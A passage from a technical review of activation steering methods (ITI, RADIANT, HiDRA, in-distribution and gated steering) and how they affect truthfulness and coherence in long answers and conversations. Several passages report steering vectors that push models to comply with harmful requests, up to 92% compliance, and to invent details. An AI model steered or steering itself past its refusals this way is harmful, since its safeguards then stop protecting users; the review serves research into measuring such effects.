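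ITI made some long answers more accurate and others only shorter, depending on the model and the task. With ITI, Llama 1's biographies had on average 5.5 fewer incorrect claims and 2.1 fewer correct ones. Incorrect claims made up 72% of this net reduction but only 47% of the original claims, so ITI did better than cutting claims at random. In Llama 1's medical answers, incorrect claims made up 38% of the reduction and 37% of the original claims, so the answers became shorter but no more accurate. In Llama 2's medical answers, the reduction was again mostly incorrect claims.

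With Llama 2, by contrast, ITI added claims to the biographies, 6.3 correct and only 0.6 incorrect. That is much better for most readers, though not a strict improvement because errors also rose slightly. It shows that steering can help without making the model leave claims out. But the starting model's biographies contained unusually few claims. The unsteered chat version of Llama 2 wrote 19.0 correct and 6.4 incorrect claims, nearly the same as ITI's 18.5 and 5.8.

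If F1 is calculated from these averages with K = 30, ITI would lower the score for Llama 1's biographies from 0.51 to 0.49 and raise the score for Llama 2's from 0.51 to 0.68. Precision alone would suggest that Llama 1 benefited more, because it rose by 10 points for Llama 1 and 6 points for Llama 2.

The researchers trained FactTune-FS on the same score they used to evaluate it, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. To check for this, they had people rate the Llama 1 answers, and the human ratings also rose, from 58% to 85% correct for biographies. They didn't report a similar check for ITI. The table has no margins of error, and the test sets were small, with 59 people and 50 medical conditions.

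Tuning also changed the writing in ways that counting claims doesn't measure. The tuned models wrote simpler, less conversational sentences, and some of their biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. A steered biography could have the same fault without getting a lower score.

These answers were also not very long. Min and colleagues' biographies contained roughly one claim for every four words, and at that density ITI's 18 to 24 claims would fill about 75 to 100 words. The test therefore covers paragraph-length answers and provides little evidence about how factual a steered answer is 500 words in.

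### Newer tests

*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few tests of truthfulness steering on answers longer than a paragraph. The researchers compared ITI with their own adaptive steering method, RADIANT, on 120 LongFact prompts, which ask for detailed descriptions that often exceed 1,000 tokens. RADIANT steers attention heads in a single layer, and only when classifiers label the current activation undesirable. LongFact has no labelled true and false answers to train on, so the researchers trained both interventions on TruthfulQA and applied them to LongFact unchanged.

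| Model and method | Precision (%) | Recall at 128 (%) | F1, reported | F1, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unsteered | 87.5 | 55.4 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, ITI | 88.0 | 56.7 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, RADIANT | 88.5 | 56.2 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 88.2 | 59.2 | 72.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B, ITI | 87.8 | 58.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Mistral-7B, RADIANT | 89.0 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 71.1 |

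The F1 scores in the last column are calculated here from the average precision and recall, because the reported F1 scores are inconsistent with those averages. The average F1 over a set of answers can't exceed the F1 of their average precision and recall, but five of the six reported scores do. The reported scores either contain an error or cover a different set of answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from them that RADIANT was the best method on both models, but ITI was slightly ahead on Qwen by the recalculated scores.

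All the differences are small. An unsteered answer contained about 80 claims, about 10 of them false, and RADIANT removed about one of those 10. With 120 answers of 80 claims each, chance could shift the difference in precision by about half a point even if every claim were independent. ITI's changes of +0.5 and −0.4 points are within that range. RADIANT's gains of just under a point on both models are somewhat more convincing, but smaller than the effect of asking GPT-4o for a shorter biography.

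The result is more useful as evidence about whether steering damages long answers. If the vectors had caused loops or cut answers short, recall should have changed, but it stayed within about a point of the unsteered model's. Loops that repeated correct claims could in principle have kept it up. So at strengths chosen on short answers, two truthfulness interventions barely changed the amount of correct information in long answers. The same researchers also steered Qwen2-7B on creative writing tasks, where its Elo rating, a score based on comparisons between models, fell from 593 to 555 with ITI and to 579 with RADIANT. Under the standard Elo formula, the text written with ITI would win about 45% of comparisons with the unsteered model's, which is a mild loss of quality.

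Papers on decoding methods sometimes include ITI as a baseline. *DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists FActScore results for biographies by the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Without steering, responses averaged 45.7 claims and a precision of 63.8%. With ITI, both were lower, at 40.8 claims and 62.4%, which works out to nearly four fewer correct claims and about one fewer incorrect claim per response. These figures may not come from an independent run, because decoding papers often copy baseline results from earlier work.

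Other recent comparisons leave out steering, including ITI. *DSCC-HS* (2025) tests biographies by the newer Qwen3-8B, whose FActScore rose from 31.7 to 33.5 with DoLa and to 41.3 with FactTune-MC. That agrees with the earlier finding that training a model for factuality works better than adjusting it while it writes. Cheng and colleagues tested DoLa on LongFact, where it changed F1 by 0.1 or less on the two Llama models and Mistral. Steering papers still rely on short answers. For example, *TRACESTEER* (October 2026) uses steering to reduce hallucination in diffusion language models and measures factual reliability with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice and short open-ended questions.

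LongFact may also be too easy to show much improvement, since unsteered models already score close to 90% for precision. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes one harder test, Factory, which uses prompts checked by people. The leading models of the time reached only about 40% on it. That leaves far more errors for a truthfulness vector to remove, although many of them might come from facts the model never learned.

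### Why short-answer gains may not carry over

On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues used ITI to raise LLaMA-7B's truthfulness-times-informativeness score from 30.5 to 43.5, a far larger gain than any of the LongFact results. The long-answer tests also used different questions and often a different model. Either change could account for much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't establish that the benefit shrinks as answers get longer.

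A constant vector can steer a model away from a misconception, but it can't supply the names and dates a biography needs. Most of the gain from ITI disappeared even on other short questions. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on two more question sets with LLaMA-7B, again using directions learned from TruthfulQA. The score, truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, rose from 87.8 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and fell from 17.2 to 17.0 on NQOpen.

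The effect of ITI also depends on the model. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, ITI didn't help the Llama 2 chat model even on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, where the average of three scores went from 40.1 to 39.8. Its failure to help with biographies is therefore little evidence about the effect of length. The LongFact test has a similar problem. For Mistral, ITI lowered the short-answer scores too. For Qwen, the published columns appear to be swapped, because the product of truthfulness and informativeness is higher than truthfulness alone, which is impossible. If they are swapped, the product stayed at about 50.

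Steering can also reduce a model's knowledge while raising its TruthfulQA score, as happened when Skifstad and colleagues steered the two Qwen models with A-LQR. Activation addition caused a larger loss. It raised the main TruthfulQA score by about 10 points on Gemma-2-2B and 13 on Llama-3-8B, but lowered MMLU accuracy by about 17 and 18 points. A model that does that much worse on general knowledge questions seems unlikely to write a more accurate biography. Steering with vectors for other traits can also introduce errors directly. Braun and colleagues found invented facts in summaries steered this way.

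A cleaner test would use the same model and subject and vary only the length of the answer. Researchers could learn a steering vector from true and false claims about people, as Tian and colleagues did, and then ask the model for biographies of 100, 300 and 1,000 words with and without steering. If steering improved precision less in the longer biographies, or reduced it, length would be the likely cause.

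### Steering with the answer in hand

Chang and Yasin (2025), in *Fusion Steering*, report larger gains in factual accuracy, but their method needs the correct answer in advance. They first gave Gemma-2-2B a question together with the correct answer and had it write an explanation. They then averaged the activations over the answer and explanation at every layer, which gave a reference vector h for each layer. When the model later saw the question alone, they moved its activations toward that reference:

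a′ = a + s(h − μ)

Here a is the activation at a token, μ is the average activation over all tokens at that layer, and s is the strength. The paper describes two settings, a steering strength and a fusion weight, but only their product affects the result. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each question, using five trials and a score that rewarded overlap with the correct answer and penalised high perplexity. The method used the correct answer both to build the vector and to choose its strength.

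The test used 260 questions that the unsteered model had answered incorrectly, taken from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With one steering strength for all layers, the model answered 9.2% of them fully correctly. With separate strengths for the early, middle and late layers, it answered 13.1% fully correctly. Because the test left out every question the model could already answer, the unsteered score was zero by design, and the results can't show whether steering would have made correct answers wrong.

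These figures are an upper estimate of what such a vector could do in normal use, where nobody knows the answer beforehand. The model still failed on 87% of the questions. Averaging over an answer and its explanation apparently preserves the general subject better than the specific fact. For example, when asked which university gave the artist El Anatsui an honorary doctorate in 2016, the model, steered at a single strength, named MIT instead of Harvard.

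Both versions also produced more answers with the lowest quality grade than the unsteered model did. One question was about the episode in which a contestant joined a television show, and the correct answer was episode 7. The unsteered model wrote a fluent sentence that named episode 4, while the model with separate strengths wrote "77777". Chang and Yasin suggest that the explanations in the reference text pushed the model to continue after it had given the answer, and that greedy decoding kept it on the same token. The limit in these tests was 100 tokens. A biography would need a different fact every few words, but a vector built from one answer pushes only toward that answer.

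## Which changes to the method reduce the damage?

Researchers have tried to reduce the damage by changing when the program steers, which tokens it steers, how strongly it steers, or which direction and parts of the network it uses. Others leave the steering unchanged and discard bad output, as Wei and colleagues did with degenerate passages of the sea story. The four methods below change the timing, position or strength of the steering. Their main tests used single replies, and only one of those tests measured truthfulness.

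### Fading the push after the first words

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered two Gemma-2 models while they solved maths word problems. Xie picked one sparse autoencoder feature as the steering vector because it was more active when the prompt contained worked solutions, and added it about four-fifths of the way through the network's layers.

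At a fixed strength of 600, the smaller model wrote "Since Since Since" instead of a solution. At 200, it solved some problems but still did poorly. The vector probably promotes an opening word more than a way of reasoning. "Since" is a sensible first word for an explanation, but a constant vector promotes it just as strongly at the second token, where a different word should follow.

Xie therefore lowered the strength at each step t, counting from 0:

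αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

The program also rescaled each steered activation to its original length. The exponent k determines how quickly the push fades. With α = 400 and ω = 0.5, the strength falls like this:

| Token | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 400 | 400 |
| 2nd | 267 | 79 |
| 5th | 133 | 4.9 |
| 10th | 73 | 0.4 |
| 100th | 8 | under 0.001 |

Fast decay (k = 3 or 4) gave better accuracy than slow decay (k = 1 or 2). With fast decay, the larger model solved 52.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 22.4% without steering.

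At k = 4, the first token receives about three quarters of the total steering, so fast decay is similar to the short spans of steering that Zhu and Zhu recommend. A thousand-token biography would receive almost no direct steering after its first sentence. Fast decay suits behaviour that the opening words can start, such as working step by step. It is less suitable for a property that every word must have, and Xie used no decay when steering models to write in lower case or in JSON.

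Truthfulness probably falls between the two. The first few words of a short answer often determine whether it repeats a misconception, but the opening of a biography doesn't determine whether a date in its eighth paragraph is correct. A program could restart the schedule at each paragraph. Vitenko's reasoning vector, which he added only at paragraph breaks, still worked in the fiftieth paragraph, but nobody appears to have tried this with a truthfulness vector.

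### Steering only the prompt

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* compares steering every token with steering only the prompt, and does so on TruthfulQA. Its own method, HiDRA, multiplies each activation x by a large random matrix A and applies a simple non-linear function σ. It adds the steering vector d in this larger space and then maps the result back:

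x′ = A⁺ σ⁻¹(σ(Ax) + αd)

A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, undoes the multiplication. The larger space can capture differences between true and false answers that don't show up in their averages. The baseline, Mean-AcT, steers with the difference between averages in the original space.

The researchers built the vectors from some of 81 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the rest. The truthfulness scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of about 40 questions. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of true answers, followed by the truthfulness-times-informativeness score.

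| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70.0 / 38.5 | 45.0 / 34.9 |
| Mean-AcT, all tokens | 62.5 / 40.6 | 55.0 / 37.1 |
| Mean-AcT, prompt only | 65.0 / 39.0 | 50.0 / 35.0 |
| HiDRA, all tokens | 62.5 / 42.2 | 57.5 / 39.1 |
| HiDRA, prompt only | 67.5 / 42.7 | 52.5 / 36.8 |

Steering made Gemma less truthful in all four runs. Its combined score rose only because more of its answers were informative, about 60% to 68% compared with 55% without steering. Steering made Llama more truthful but less informative.

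In all four comparisons, prompt-only steering gives a share of true answers between the unsteered and all-token shares. It therefore looks like a weaker version of all-token steering, with less benefit on Llama and less harm on Gemma. But the two methods differ by only 2.5 to 5 points, or one or two of the 40 questions. The paper's margin of error, calculated over five runs, doesn't account for how the result might change with a different set of 40 questions.

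In the same study, both positions got identical scores on several multiple-choice benchmarks. This would be expected if the model only rates given answers, because it then generates no tokens that the two positions could treat differently. These benchmarks can't show whether prompt-only steering protects the writing.

The loss of control is clearer in a larger test with a vector that makes models comply with harmful requests. HiDRA made models comply with 81% to 92% of 100 requests when it steered every token, and with 57% to 76% when it steered only the prompt. Prompt-only steering may also damage the text, since steering the whole prompt broke the text at far lower strengths than steering the output in tests by Gao and colleagues.

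Two alternative choices of σ raised compliance to 95% and 99% but often produced repeated words or phrases near the end of the response. The researchers attribute this to instability when mapping back. With a plain cube, for example, adding 0.001 at zero becomes a change of 0.1 after taking the cube root. This is one of the few reports that place the damage late in an answer, although it rests on reading samples.

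### Keeping activations plausible

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a new strength for every token and layer. They first record the activations of prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour, and reduce them to a few main dimensions. For any new activation h, they can then measure its distance D from the centre of this group, counted in units of the group's normal spread in each direction. The limit ε is the distance that contains 95% of the group. The rule is to choose

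the largest α for which D(h + αv) ≤ ε

This is a quadratic equation, so the program can solve it directly. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the program uses the strength that brings it closest. The program steers only layers where the vector separates the two kinds of example well.

Suppose the plausible region is a circle of radius 3 around (0, 0), and the steering vector is one unit long and points to the right.

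| Activation before | Strength chosen | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| (−5, 0) | 8 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| (4, 0) | −1 | (3, 0) |
| (−5, 4) | 5 | (0, 4) |

The third activation had gone too far, so the rule pulls it back. The rule also pushes the second activation to the edge of the region, even though it was already at the centre. In-distribution steering therefore limits how far a push can go, but it still moves tokens that were already good. The threshold methods of Herbster and colleagues, by contrast, don't move tokens already on the honest side.

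The test covered six models and three open-ended tasks, with answers of up to 150 tokens. The vectors pushed the models to invent details, prefer short-term rewards and comply with harmful requests. In the table, control is the share of failing responses that steering fixed, and it is negative if steering spoiled responses that had succeeded. All figures are averages over the models and tasks, calculated from the published results.

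| Method | Control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| CAA, α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-distribution steering gave the most control, but fixed-strength CAA at α = 1 had lower average perplexity on every model. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two methods were not equally strong. On two of the three tasks, CAA at α = 1 had almost no effect. On the third, the harmful requests, it was effective. There it matched or beat in-distribution steering for control on three of the six models and had lower perplexity on all six. The main advantage of in-distribution steering is therefore that one setting worked across tasks. The results don't show that it does less damage than a fixed strength tuned for each task.

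Results can be very sensitive to a fixed steering strength. On Llama-3.2-1B, raising the strength α from 1 to 1.5 reduced control on the harmful requests from 0.73 to 0.05. The judge counted collapsed or repetitive text as a failure, so the score may have dropped because stronger steering produced such text.

MERA is also adaptive. It pushes an activation only as far as a threshold and leaves it alone if it has already passed. But on the harmful requests it spoiled every successful response from two Llama models and raised perplexity as high as 27.5. This may be because Vogels and colleagues set the threshold on a spam classification task for text messages. An adaptive rule can do as much harm as a fixed one if its threshold comes from a different kind of text.

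The same problem could affect in-distribution steering in a long answer. The method estimates which activations are plausible from the last token of each prompt, then applies that estimate to every token of the reply. Activations late in the reply may normally lie elsewhere, in which case the method would keep moving them toward values typical of the end of a prompt.

### Steering when a detector finds a problem

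Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a detector to an existing steering method. For a simple vector, their rule is

h′ = h + g(h) λv

Here g(h) is the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the activation h belongs to unwanted text, so a token that looks harmless receives almost no push. The detector, called a gate, is a logistic regression at each layer. The researchers trained it on 32 sentences with the unwanted property and 32 neutral ones, averaging the activations over each sentence because they had no labels for single words.

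The tests of the gate (DSAS) used steering vectors meant to reduce toxicity. For a fair comparison, every method had to stay within the same quality limits. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on MMLU could fall by at most 3%. The table shows the lowest percentage of toxic output each method reached within those limits.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
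|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |

The gate helped in all six comparisons. These results are stronger evidence than those for in-distribution steering because the methods had the same quality limit. But neither quality measure would detect a loop in the model's own answer.

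The gate reduces how often the model is strongly steered, but the text can still break down when it is. In one test, researchers steered Qwen or Gemma-style text models away from the subject of bananas and gave them the opening of a fairy tale unrelated to bananas. With ordinary CAA, the story turned into remarks about programming. With the gate, it continued as a story, even at twice the steering strength. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, however, the gated model wrote that "He lives in the file".

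Gating could help a lot with long text. If the average gate value were 0.1, a 1,000-token answer would receive as much total steering as a 100-token answer without the gate. But this depends on the detector continuing to work as the answer grows. It was trained on normal sentences, and nobody knows how it would rate text that steering has already made strange.

A useless detector would do limited harm, since its values would stay near 0.5 and every token would get about half the push. A confidently wrong detector would hurt truthfulness more. Suppose a biography contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the detector is right 83% of the time, about as accurate as Li and colleagues' best probe. It would flag about 8 of the false claims and about 15 of the 90 true ones. The strong push would then fall on about 23 claims instead of 100, but most of those 23 would be true. The detector would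 also be unlikely to catch an error that the model represents as true.

The gate costs little computing time. Text generation was 2% to 6% slower than with CAA alone.

### What the remedies have been tested on

The table adds remedies from earlier experiments. "Long text" means long answers unless the entry says otherwise.

| Remedy | Long text | Several turns | Truthfulness or honesty | Main cost |
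|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying strength (Xie) | No | No | No | Almost no direct control after about ten tokens |
| Prompt-only steering (HiDRA) | No | No | About 40 short questions | Weaker control |
| In-distribution steering (Vogels and colleagues) | Up to 150 tokens | No | No, one task rewarded invented details | Perplexity slightly above that of CAA |
| Gated steering (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | Not in the main tests | Not in the main tests | Main tests on toxicity | Depends on a detector |
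| Target and mirror steering (Herbster and colleagues) | No | 5 for honesty, 10 for compassion | Honesty | Less useful answers (target) or fading control (mirror) |
| Cleaner vectors (Xenos and colleagues) | No | 20, with topics | Short answers | Needs examples of other concepts |
| Protecting attention (Luo and colleagues) | Long prompts, with a formatting vector | No | Short answers | Needs an analysis of attention heads |
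| Steering selected heads (ITI) | LongFact | No | Yes | Little or no gain in long answers |
| Rejecting bad passages (Wei and colleagues) | Over a million tokens | No | No | Extra generation and weaker control |

No study has tested any of these remedies for truthfulness over both long answers and several turns. Rejecting bad passages has the strongest results on long text and requires the fewest assumptions about why the text went wrong. It could work alongside any of the other remedies, because it acts on finished passages and they act on activations.

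Some of these changes could work against each other. For example, a gate that applies steering only to suspicious tokens would have little effect if a decaying schedule had already reduced the steering strength to nearly zero by the time the first false claim appeared.

### Prompting under the same conditions

Xie noticed that each vector tended to make the model begin with a particular word, and tested simply adding that word to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, where an answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

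| Model and vector | Steered | Word in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, average difference | 13.0 | 16.4 ("If") |
| Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder feature | 18.9 | 18.4 ("Since") |
| Gemma-2-9B, average difference | 58.7 | 58.2 ("First") |
| Gemma-2-9B, autoencoder feature | 52.2 | 51.6 ("to") |

Prompting with one word worked about as well as steering. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt worked better than either, with 27.3% on the smaller model and 69.7% on the larger one. The decaying schedule prevented the loops, but it had little advantage over prompting on these problems.

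On one of the formatting tasks, a fixed-strength steering vector made a Gemma-2 chat model write in lower case 95.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a written instruction. Constant steering may be more reliable for a property that every word must have, because the model can stop following an instruction partway through.

The main comparisons for HiDRA, in-distribution steering and the gate include other steering methods but no prompt asking for the same behaviour, so they don't show whether these remedies would beat a good instruction. In earlier studies that tested prompting, it was often competitive, as with few-shot prompting against ITI and repeated instructions against the original *DIAL* adapter. The reason to use steering is clearer when the prompt itself is the problem, as in the honesty tests where the system prompt told the model to deceive.

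### A test procedure for long use

The experiments suggest a practical way to choose a strength for long answers or conversations:

1. **Set the length first.** Decide how long the answers and conversations will be in real use, and keep the same sampler settings throughout. Use short answers only to rule out strengths that already fail, then test the rest at full length.
2. **Run the alternatives at the same length.** These are the unsteered model and a model with a written instruction. Without them, ordinary drift and the normal fall in factual precision would look like steering damage.
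3. **Report long answers by position.** Divide each answer into blocks of, say, 100 tokens. For each block, give the share of intact answers that break down there, the number of different factual claims, and the share that are correct.
4. **Report conversations by turn.** Score the steered trait, coherence, relevance and repetition separately, and let the judge see the earlier turns. Ask some late questions again without the conversation, to check whether the earlier turns caused any change.
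5. **Choose by the end, not the average.** Reject any strength whose last block or last turn falls too far below the unsteered model's, then pick the most truthful of those left. Confirm the choice on new prompts.

Herbster and colleagues steered for compassion at a fixed strength. The steered output met their minimum for coherence on single replies but not by the tenth turn of a conversation, so the fifth step would have ruled this steering out.

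A test with few conversations can also miss breakdowns. If none of 20 conversations breaks down, the true breakdown rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If none of 100 breaks down, the limit falls to 3%.

Testing at full length need not take a great deal of work. Sweeping 15 settings over all 817 TruthfulQA questions, at 50 tokens per answer, generates about 610,000 tokens. Generating 100 answers of 1,000 tokens for each setting would take 1.5 million, about two and a half times as many. Checking the claims would take more work than generating the text, but a researcher could limit the checking to the few settings that remain coherent to the end.
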